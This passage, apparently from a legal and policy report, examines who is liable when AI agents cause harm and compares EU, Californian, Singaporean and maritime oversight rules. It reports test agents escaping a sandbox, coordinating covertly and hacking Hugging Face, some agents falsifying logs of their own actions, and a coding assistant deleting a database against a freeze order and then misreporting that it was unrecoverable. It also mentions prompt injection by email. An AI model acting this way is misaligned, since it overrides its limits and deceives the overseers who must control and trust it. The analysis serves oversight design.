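The most instructive enforcement case comes from California, which licenses driverless taxis under its own rules. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The software had not detected that she was underneath, so it used a fallback that is normally sensible, moving out of traffic.

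California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. The authorities could take the whole fleet off the road without first finding an individual to blame. In November 2024, the US Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators and would pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Like the British offences over false safety information, the criminal case concerned what the company had concealed, not how the taxi drove.

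## What the law asks of people who oversee AI agents

AI agents have no equivalent of a ship's master in European, Californian or Singaporean law. A company can connect an agent to its email, source code or bank account and tell an employee to monitor it. As with driverless vehicles, most of the legal duties fall on companies. The employee has few duties under AI law, but also no immunity like the one Britain has created for the person in a self-driving car.

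### Setting limits, approving, reviewing and stopping

Suppose a recruitment firm uses an agent to sort job applications, write to candidates and book interviews. Before the agent starts, someone sets its permissions, for example letting it read applications but not delete them. While it works, the employee overseeing it approves or refuses particular actions, such as sending 40 rejections, and stops the run if it starts writing to the wrong people. Afterwards the employee reviews the results, perhaps by rereading a sample of the rejected applications.

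Permissions protect the firm even when nobody is watching, as long as the agent cannot get around them. The other controls depend on the employee. A review may come too late, because the firm cannot take back a rejection that a candidate has already read, and an employee will stop a run only after noticing that something is wrong.

Approvals also take a lot of time. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to check, the employee spends 100 minutes a day on that agent. Five such agents would take more than eight hours, so the employee would have to skim the requests, approve them in bulk or let the agents proceed without asking.

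Several parties may share responsibility for the result. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the underlying model, and a software vendor may build the recruitment agent on top of it. The recruitment firm deploys the agent, and one of the firm's employees watches it. One company can have more than one of these roles, as OpenAI does when it tests its own agents and is both developer and user.

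### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act limits its main oversight rules to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. An AI agent used for recruitment would probably be high-risk. An agent that writes software usually would not be, even if it could do serious damage.

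These rules do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for Annex I products is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Article 14 requires the "provider" of a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider is the company that develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of their own automation bias.

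The article sets no minimum standard for how well oversight must work. A provider could give overseers a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button without measuring how many of the agent's mistakes they catch. The most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

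Article 26 requires the "deployer", which uses the system under its own authority, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to stop the agent arguably lacks the authority, and one who has five seconds for each application arguably lacks the support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months, compared with 30 days under the MASS Code.

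A deployer can become a provider without intending to. Under article 25, this happens when a company changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system that is not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that turned an office assistant into a tool for rejecting job applicants could therefore owe the design duties in article 14 as well.

A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller firms have lower limits. The employee owes no duty under either article because they work under the firm's authority. A self-employed recruiter who used the same agent would be its deployer and could be fined personally.

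### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has taken a narrower approach with a 2025 law, AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under this law, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule "narrow but targeted" and says it took effect on 1 January 2026.

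If a firm's AI recruitment agent sent one candidate's medical history to all the others, the firm could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. The firm could still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the vendor was partly to blame.

AB 316 does not create a right to compensation, so the candidate still needs an ordinary legal claim, such as negligence. A California Legislature analysis of the bill cites the State's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. But California courts generally reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, and many of agents' mistakes will cause only such losses.

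A company that may not argue "the agent did it by itself" can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. This foreseeability defence could bring back much of what the law excludes. The better answer is that a company which knows its agents are unpredictable can foresee misbehaviour in general, even if it cannot foresee the details. Courts will have to decide how much detail a company must have been able to foresee.

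### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's framework is the only one of the three written specifically for AI agents. It was launched on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Under the framework, as summarised in Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, organisations should assess risks and limit agents' powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls, and give users information and training.

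The framework recommends choosing in advance which actions need human approval, especially irreversible ones or those with serious consequences. The recruitment firm might require approval before the agent sends rejections but not each time it opens an application. This could cut the requests from 200 a day to ten, few enough for the employee to read properly. The framework also recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time, which article 14 does not expressly require.

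The framework is a set of guidelines, so nobody can be fined for ignoring this advice. A court could still treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

| | Developer or vendor | Company using the agent | Employee overseeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Must make effective oversight possible | Must assign competent people with authority and support | No duty under articles 14 and 26 |
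| California's AB 316 | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy, if sued for using it |
| Singapore's framework | Not the main audience | Should set limits, approval points and training | No new liability |

### When the overseer is personally liable

None of these rules makes the employee liable merely for being the overseer, but ordinary law still applies to the employee. If an employee approved a payment without reading it and the money went to the wrong person, the victim might be able to sue both the employee and the employer for negligence.

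The employer would usually pay, because it is vicariously liable for its employees, as a shipowner is. California also requires employers to reimburse employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs. A freelance overseer may have neither protection.

Professionals are more exposed to liability because they often have personal duties that predate AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge relied on lawyers' existing duty to check what they file. Doctors have a similar personal duty when they approve an agent's prescriptions, unlike office workers who approve its calendar entries.

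This could change in the United States. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models or the models carry out cyberattacks. If "users" included employees, a law aimed at large companies could also apply to the individual employees who operate the models.

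### How often people approve and interrupt

The best figures on everyday oversight come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They can approve its actions one at a time or let it proceed without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

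Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That may be a sensible use of their time, but the figures do not measure how many mistakes they missed.

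Anthropic also reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The share of harmful requests they refused would be a better measure. Still, a person who has approved 93 of the last 100 requests may read the next one less carefully, especially after many hours of use. Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week.

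These results probably show oversight under favourable conditions. Programmers understand the work, chose the task themselves and can usually restore an earlier version of their code. A recruiter watching an agent that the company bought may have none of these advantages. Anthropic also sells the product it is studying, although few other organisations have enough data to do so.

### Do reviewers correct the AI's mistakes?

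In an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
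| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a company that tested its overseers only on cases where the system was right would not see the difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the scans right. The experiment was small, and its participants knew that no patient depended on their answers.

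*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

Human review is therefore most useful when the overseer has information the agent lacks, such as the fact that a candidate's career gap was parental leave. It is least useful when the agent is usually right and the overseer has to guess when it is wrong, which will happen more often as agents improve. Most of these experiments also tested a single judgement at a time, whereas an agent may make a mistake at step 30 of 200 and still produce a final result that looks fine.

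In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require human discretion or "meaningful" human input. Green argues from the evidence that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them.

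Green argues that such policies fail to help and also do harm. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm to decide welfare benefits can justify it by pointing to the official who reviews each decision, even though the review doesn't make the algorithm more accurate. If a family wrongly loses its benefits, the official can also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the agency and the vendor.

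Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan and could reject it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), share the concern that lawmakers often add a person without considering that person's purpose. But they point out that correcting errors is only one purpose. A person can also keep a service running when the software fails, explain a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, or slow the process down. A rejected candidate may reasonably want to speak to someone at the recruitment firm, even if that person is no better at choosing employees than the agent.

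*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, enough self-control and suitable intentions. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover power and knowledge fairly well. Self-control depends heavily on fatigue and workload, which the Act covers only through the vague word "support".

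Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test their systems and meet requirements for accuracy and security. These requirements are a good answer to the charge that oversight replaces other safeguards, but regulators still have to enforce them. If regulators mostly check whether a deployer has appointed and trained an overseer, because that is easy to check, the Act will work much as Green fears.

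Green's argument is more persuasive as a case for demanding evidence that human oversight works than as a case against having overseers. A company that wants credit for human review should be able to show how often its reviewers catch mistakes. Dropping the oversight requirement would leave many flawed systems in use with nobody assigned to stop them.

### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

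In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills. They were supposed to stay inside a closed environment and work separately.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway.

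The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, so one person reading around the clock would have had about six seconds for each. Nobody could have supervised the agents by approving every action, so OpenAI depended on the limits around them and on its monitoring.

Neither the limits nor the monitoring stopped the attack. KQED reports that Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI, the overseer, made the connection.

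METR's investigation has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that no removal important to its conclusions went undisclosed. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

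The investigation focused on the agents and did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or planned remedies. It is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of which managers or engineers should have stopped them.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. A court deciding what an overseer could have seen would need records that the agents could not alter.

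### Whom California is suing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It does not name an engineer, a manager or the chief executive. The case title also includes "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the State add other defendants later.

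The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers the whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Bonta argues that testing dangerous agents without adequate protection is also a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

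Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. On this theory, the company failed in how it set up and monitored its tests, so the State does not have to prove that any particular employee was careless.

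The complaint also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is strong evidence of a continuing danger, which matters for the nuisance claim and for a court order. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen the July attack, unless enough of the incidents happened before it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also said OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Pointing out that other developers have identified the same problem may help OpenAI more with public opinion than in court, since a danger known throughout the industry is easier to foresee.

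AB 316 seems to fit this case well, but perhaps not perfectly, because it bars the autonomy defence when AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the People of California. The State can argue that a public nuisance harms the people by definition, while OpenAI could answer that the direct victim was Hugging Face. A claim by Hugging Face would avoid that dispute.

Even if the AI Act's oversight articles had been in force, they would probably not have covered the tests. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, and testing hacking skills is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. Articles 14 and 26 would therefore not require a developer to appoint a trained overseer for thousands of experimental agents, although the recruitment firm would have to appoint one for its agent.

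Other authorities and plaintiffs have also targeted OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names the chief executive in its title, but the subpoena it announces is addressed to the company. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a nonprofit's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of failing to restrain agents it knew were out of control.

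Private plaintiffs sometimes sue people lower in the hierarchy. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate case against OpenAI, lists Altman and ten unidentified employees among the defendants. Being named in a complaint does not make employees liable, but they may have to hire a lawyer and hand over emails even if they had no power to stop the agents.

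## Which ship rules could work for AI agents

An online shop might use 40 AI agents to answer customers who return goods, issue refunds and charge for replacements, while one employee watches them. The employee's job resembles a remote ship operator's, since both supervise software and are expected to step in. The shop could adapt eight measures from shipping. Some are in the MASS Code, while others, such as an automatic review of staffing when a company adds a ship, are improvements the Code still needs.

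| Ship measure | What agents would need first | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|
| One named person at any moment | A list of all running agents, and power to stop them | The company; EU regulators for high-risk uses |
| Recorded handover | Approval rights that pass from one login to another | The company |
| Operational envelope | Permissions the agent cannot change | The company, and the banks and websites its agents deal with |
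| Tested fallback state | A way to finish or undo half-done work | The company, through its contract with the vendor |
| Certified control room | A test standard and independent examiners | Insurers or large customers, and later a legislature |
| Staffing limit | Measurements of workload and missed errors | Insurers or workplace regulators |
| Logs that reconstruct decisions | Storage the agents cannot edit | A legislature |
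| A paying party with insurance | A rule naming the payer, and insurers willing to sell cover | A legislature |

### Naming the person in charge

The shop could start naming one responsible employee per shift right away. But the role would mean little unless that employee could stop every agent without asking the sales manager, much as a ship's master can refuse to sail. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes human control of agents as often nominal. A person can review each step or shut the agent down, but most software engineers let it finish and intervene only if they dislike the result.

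Agents can also create other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls these "replicants" and notes that some persist and run their own workflows. The employee could be responsible for agents that nobody assigned to them. A sensible rule would put every new agent under the same employee as the agent that created it, and stop it when its creator stops. That requires a way to trace new agents, such as the identifiers proposed in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which could link sub-agents to the original agent.

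Handing over supervision of an AI agent should be easier than a handover at sea, where command and steering can pass at different times. The shop's software could transfer responsibility and approval rights in a single recorded step. It could also hold new requests while the two employees talk, whereas a ship in traffic cannot wait during a handover.

However, the employee may not be the only person directing the agents. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, lacks adequate tools for dealing with developers who keep influencing an agent after someone else starts using it. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that favours certain retailers because of instructions its user never sees. The shop should therefore insist on seeing the vendor's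 standing instructions before holding an employee responsible for the results.

### Forty agents and one employee

If each of the 40 agents asks for approval 15 times an hour, the employee must make 600 decisions an hour, with six seconds for each. An operational envelope can reduce the load. The shop might let agents refund or charge up to €50 on the card the customer used, and refer all other requests to the employee. If agents refer 2% of requests, the employee has 12 decisions an hour and five minutes for each.

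| | Employee approves everything | Envelope refers 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per hour | 600 | 12 |
| Time for each | 6 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Actions per hour that nobody checks | 0 | 588 |

The last row shows the drawback. An agent that misreads the returns policy and wrongly charges customers €45 stays inside the envelope, so no one sees the mistake until a customer complains.

The trade is worthwhile only if enough of the errors are among the requests referred to the employee. If six of the 600 requests are wrong, and the employee catches 30% of errors in six seconds but 90% in five minutes, an employee who has to approve every request catches 1.8 errors an hour. With the envelope, the employee catches 2.7 if three of the six errors are referred, but only 0.9 if one is. The employee therefore catches more errors with the envelope only if more than a third of them are referred (30%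 divided by 90%). A limit based on the size of the payment will do badly if most errors are in small payments.

Spot checks catch few of the errors an agent makes inside its envelope. If the employee needed only three minutes per referral, they would have 24 minutes left each hour, enough to check eight of the 588 other actions. If three of those 588 were errors, the employee would find about one error in every 24 hours of work, while more than 70 went through. Spot checks can give a reasonable estimate of the error rate, but they do little to protect individual customers.

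Twelve referrals an hour is also only an average. If the payment system failed and all 40 agents each made a referral at once, the last referral would wait more than three hours. The shop needs a second person on call for the same reason a ROC does.

### Drawing the envelope

A ship's envelope includes its area of operation, traffic and weather. IMO expects each autonomous system to be able to detect whether it is operating within its design conditions. A ship can measure the wind, for example, but an AI agent may not detect that a customer's email contains hidden instructions written to manipulate it.

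The shop should therefore base its envelope on what the agents are able to do, not on whether they recognise an unusual situation. An agent without access to the payroll cannot make salary payments, even if it receives an email with instructions to do so. Limiting access works for refunds because the shop can list the permitted actions. It works much less well for an agent that writes software, since a single permitted change to a program can have almost any effect.

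A bill in the US Congress would make some envelopes compulsory. The AI AGENT Act, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced in July, would require user authorisation that is documented, limited in scope and revocable, according to The Regulatory Review. The bill focuses on agents that consumers use for online shopping and similar activities (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so it would probably not cover the shop's own agents.

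### Stopping halfway through a task

Pausing an agent can be a poor fallback state if the agent is partway through a task. If a shop's agent has charged a customer for a replacement but not yet ordered it, a pause leaves the customer without the money or the goods. The safe response is to place the order or reverse the charge. The shop could test this by stopping agents at random moments in a copy of its system and checking what they leave unfinished.

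Some tasks may have no safe stopping point. An agent defending a network against an intruder does harm if it stops and may do harm if it continues. A company should not give such a task to an agent unless a person or a simpler program can take over at once. For the same reason, a qualified person stays on board a ship that has no reliable fallback.

Telling an agent to stop is also not enough. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, despite an explicit instruction to freeze all changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Under the MASS Code's chapter on security, if an intruder compromises a control room, a separate mechanism should cut off the room's communications and control, and the ship should enter a fallback state or pass to another control location.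 The equivalent for agents is a switch they cannot access that cancels their passwords and payment rights, along with those of any agents they have created.

### Testing the people and keeping the records

If the rule of one ROC certificate per ship applied to agents, the shop would need 40 certificates and a new application every time it duplicated an agent. An examiner could instead certify the whole arrangement by slipping 20 requests known to be wrong into an ordinary shift, some near its end, and counting how many the employee catches. Measured figures would then replace the assumed 30% and 90%.

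The staffing limit should then depend on referrals per hour. A limit on the number of agents would mean little, because some systems can already direct up to 100 sub-agents. If each of the shop's 40 agents directed 100, there would be 4,040 agents within minutes. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that even one agent acting at machine speed exceeds a person's span of control. That is right if the person has to follow every action, but less so if they handle only exceptions.

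The company can meet a limit on referrals by widening the envelope. Raising the threshold from €50 to €200, for example, would reduce the employee's workload but let more actions go unchecked. Any such change should therefore trigger the same review as adding agents.

Logs are the easiest measure to copy from ships. If each request produced ten kilobytes of text, a year of round-the-clock records would fill about 53 gigabytes, so the shop would have no reason to delete them after 30 days. The log should include the model's version and instructions, what it had read and who was in charge. A separate system must write the log, because some of the agents in OpenAI's July test falsified records of their own actions.

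Customers would also need access to an agent's records. According to Biometric Update, the draft of Warner's bill would require consumer agents to keep real-time records and give them to the consumer on request.

### Making someone pay

If the shop had to pay, as a shipowner normally does, a wrongly charged customer could claim without having to find out which agent made the mistake or whether the vendor's software caused it. The shop could then try to recover the money from the vendor.

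Legal scholars disagree about how far older law already supports this result. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) draws an analogy with an employer's vicarious liability for its employees. But that doctrine requires a wrong by another person, and *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that AI is legally property and has no duties it could breach. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) adds that the doctrine depends on the employer's control, which an agent's independence weakens. A company could then profit from an agent's independence and also cite it as a reason not to pay damages.

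Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that rules made for humans should not be imposed on software. They say ordinary software engineering, in which an agent's requests pass through servers, already constrains AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law constrains human agents. In an earlier version, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), they also warned that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for it. This is a good argument against treating an agent as an employee, but not against envelopes, which are the kind of constraint Desai and Riedl favour, or against making the company pay.

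Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for understanding the problem but doubts some of its usual remedies, because monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. If so, the case for a clear rule on compensation is stronger, since compensation does not depend on anyone having watched the agent.

Others think existing law needs little change. Herbosch, whose article The Regulatory Review summarises, proposes small, specific changes to tort law, such as treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. In England, a panel of legal experts concluded in July that the law can largely deal with harm from AI without special rules, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that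 the panel also thought developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. That may be fair to the shop, but a customer who has lost €45 must then work out whether to sue the shop or a software company.

Making the shop strictly liable, as a tanker owner is for an oil spill, would settle this. It would be a big step, because few legal regimes make people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor avoid (*An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025).

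### Who would insure the agents

Compulsory insurance can work only if insurers are willing to sell it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April news report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. If a legislature made cover compulsory while insurers were withdrawing it, the requirement would effectively ban many companies from using AI agents.

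Compulsory insurance for AI has already had one setback in Europe. Faure and Li (2022) examined proposals for it from the EU debate in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

An operational envelope could make agents easier to insure because it limits the possible loss. If every unchecked action at the shop were a wrong charge of €50, customers would lose €29,400 an hour. If the shop could show that it would notice the wrong charges within four hours, an insurer would face direct losses of about €118,000 at most. Nobody can calculate a maximum loss this way for an agent with free access to a company's source code.

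A deposit could take the place of insurance. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings, which capped the owner's liability. An agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. As with the tonnage cap in shipping, victims would depend on lawmakers to set the sum high enough.

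### Suing the ship, suing the agent

Maritime law also allows a claim against the ship itself. A court can arrest the vessel and sell it if the owner does not appear. Similarly, Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose that a court could seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software if its owner has died or cannot be identified.

An agent's funds are a more promising target for arrest than its software. An arrested ship is valuable and cannot be in two places, but an agent's software may have a thousand identical copies. Leibo and colleagues call this problem a lack of "identity friction", since a sanctioned agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials.

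Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property and be sued. Its actions would have legal effect only with its digital certificate, which would connect each one to a human owner. The AI systems would also have a reason to avoid paying damages, because they would need the company's money to pursue their goals. But an owner could leave an A-corp with almost no assets, like a shipping company whose only ship has sunk.

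Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she tests five liability doctrines on three situations: one firm builds and uses the agent, the developer and user are separate but known, or nobody can identify either. All five fail in the last situation because no responsible party can be found. She proposes six layers of rules based on those for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability and suspension.

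Rajagopalan has the better argument when a company's own employee oversees its agents. The company already has a bank account and can be sued, so putting a new legal person between it and its customers would mainly let it shift the blame.

### A register without a flag State

Ship rules depend on a register that connects each ship to an owner and a State. Agents have no comparable register, though engineers have designed parts of one. *MAGIQ* (2026) describes a system that cryptographically ties each agent to a user and a particular device. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes one that confirms an agent is linked to a legal entity without revealing the user's identity. For compensation to work, a court would need a way to find out who the user is.

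Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes three tiers of registration for agents. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier, and the standard tier adds legal protections as an incentive to register. Warner's bill would set up a register of trusted consumer agents at the Federal Trade Commission.

Banks and websites could enforce registration before any State did, by refusing to deal with agents without a valid identifier. They would act rather like port States, which can detain a ship whatever its flag. But an agent, unlike a ship, may be able to hide what it is by passing for a human customer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that identifiers could be stolen.

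*From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* explains that falsely flagged ships count as stateless and that any State may enforce its laws against them. A similar rule would let any website or bank block an AI agent with a false identifier without waiting for the agent's home country to act.

### Missing institutions and harder differences

Governments and companies could create the register, examiner and willing insurer that AI agents lack, so their absence does not show that the ship rules are unsuitable. A company can also make an agent's work easier to bound by keeping the agent out of settings the company cannot describe, just as a flag State can keep an uncrewed ship out of a crowded strait.

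Speed is a more basic difference. A ship's supervisor may have three minutes to prevent a collision, but an agent can send a thousand emails before anyone has read the first. Where no person can react in time, the restraint has to be built into the software. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal actions even when they would serve the user's goals, a proposal also summarised in The Regulatory Review. An agent can refuse as quickly as it can act, but how well this works depends on how reliably it recognises what is illegal.

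Ship rules offer little help with agents that influence one another. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after communicating on a shared message board, whereas one ship breaking the collision regulations does not lead others to break them. Limits on individual agents do not always constrain the group. At the shop, a fraudster who opened 40 complaints could collect €2,000 in refunds without any agent exceeding its €50 limit. The envelope therefore needs group limits, such as a maximum total refund per customer, and should specify which agents may communicate with each other.
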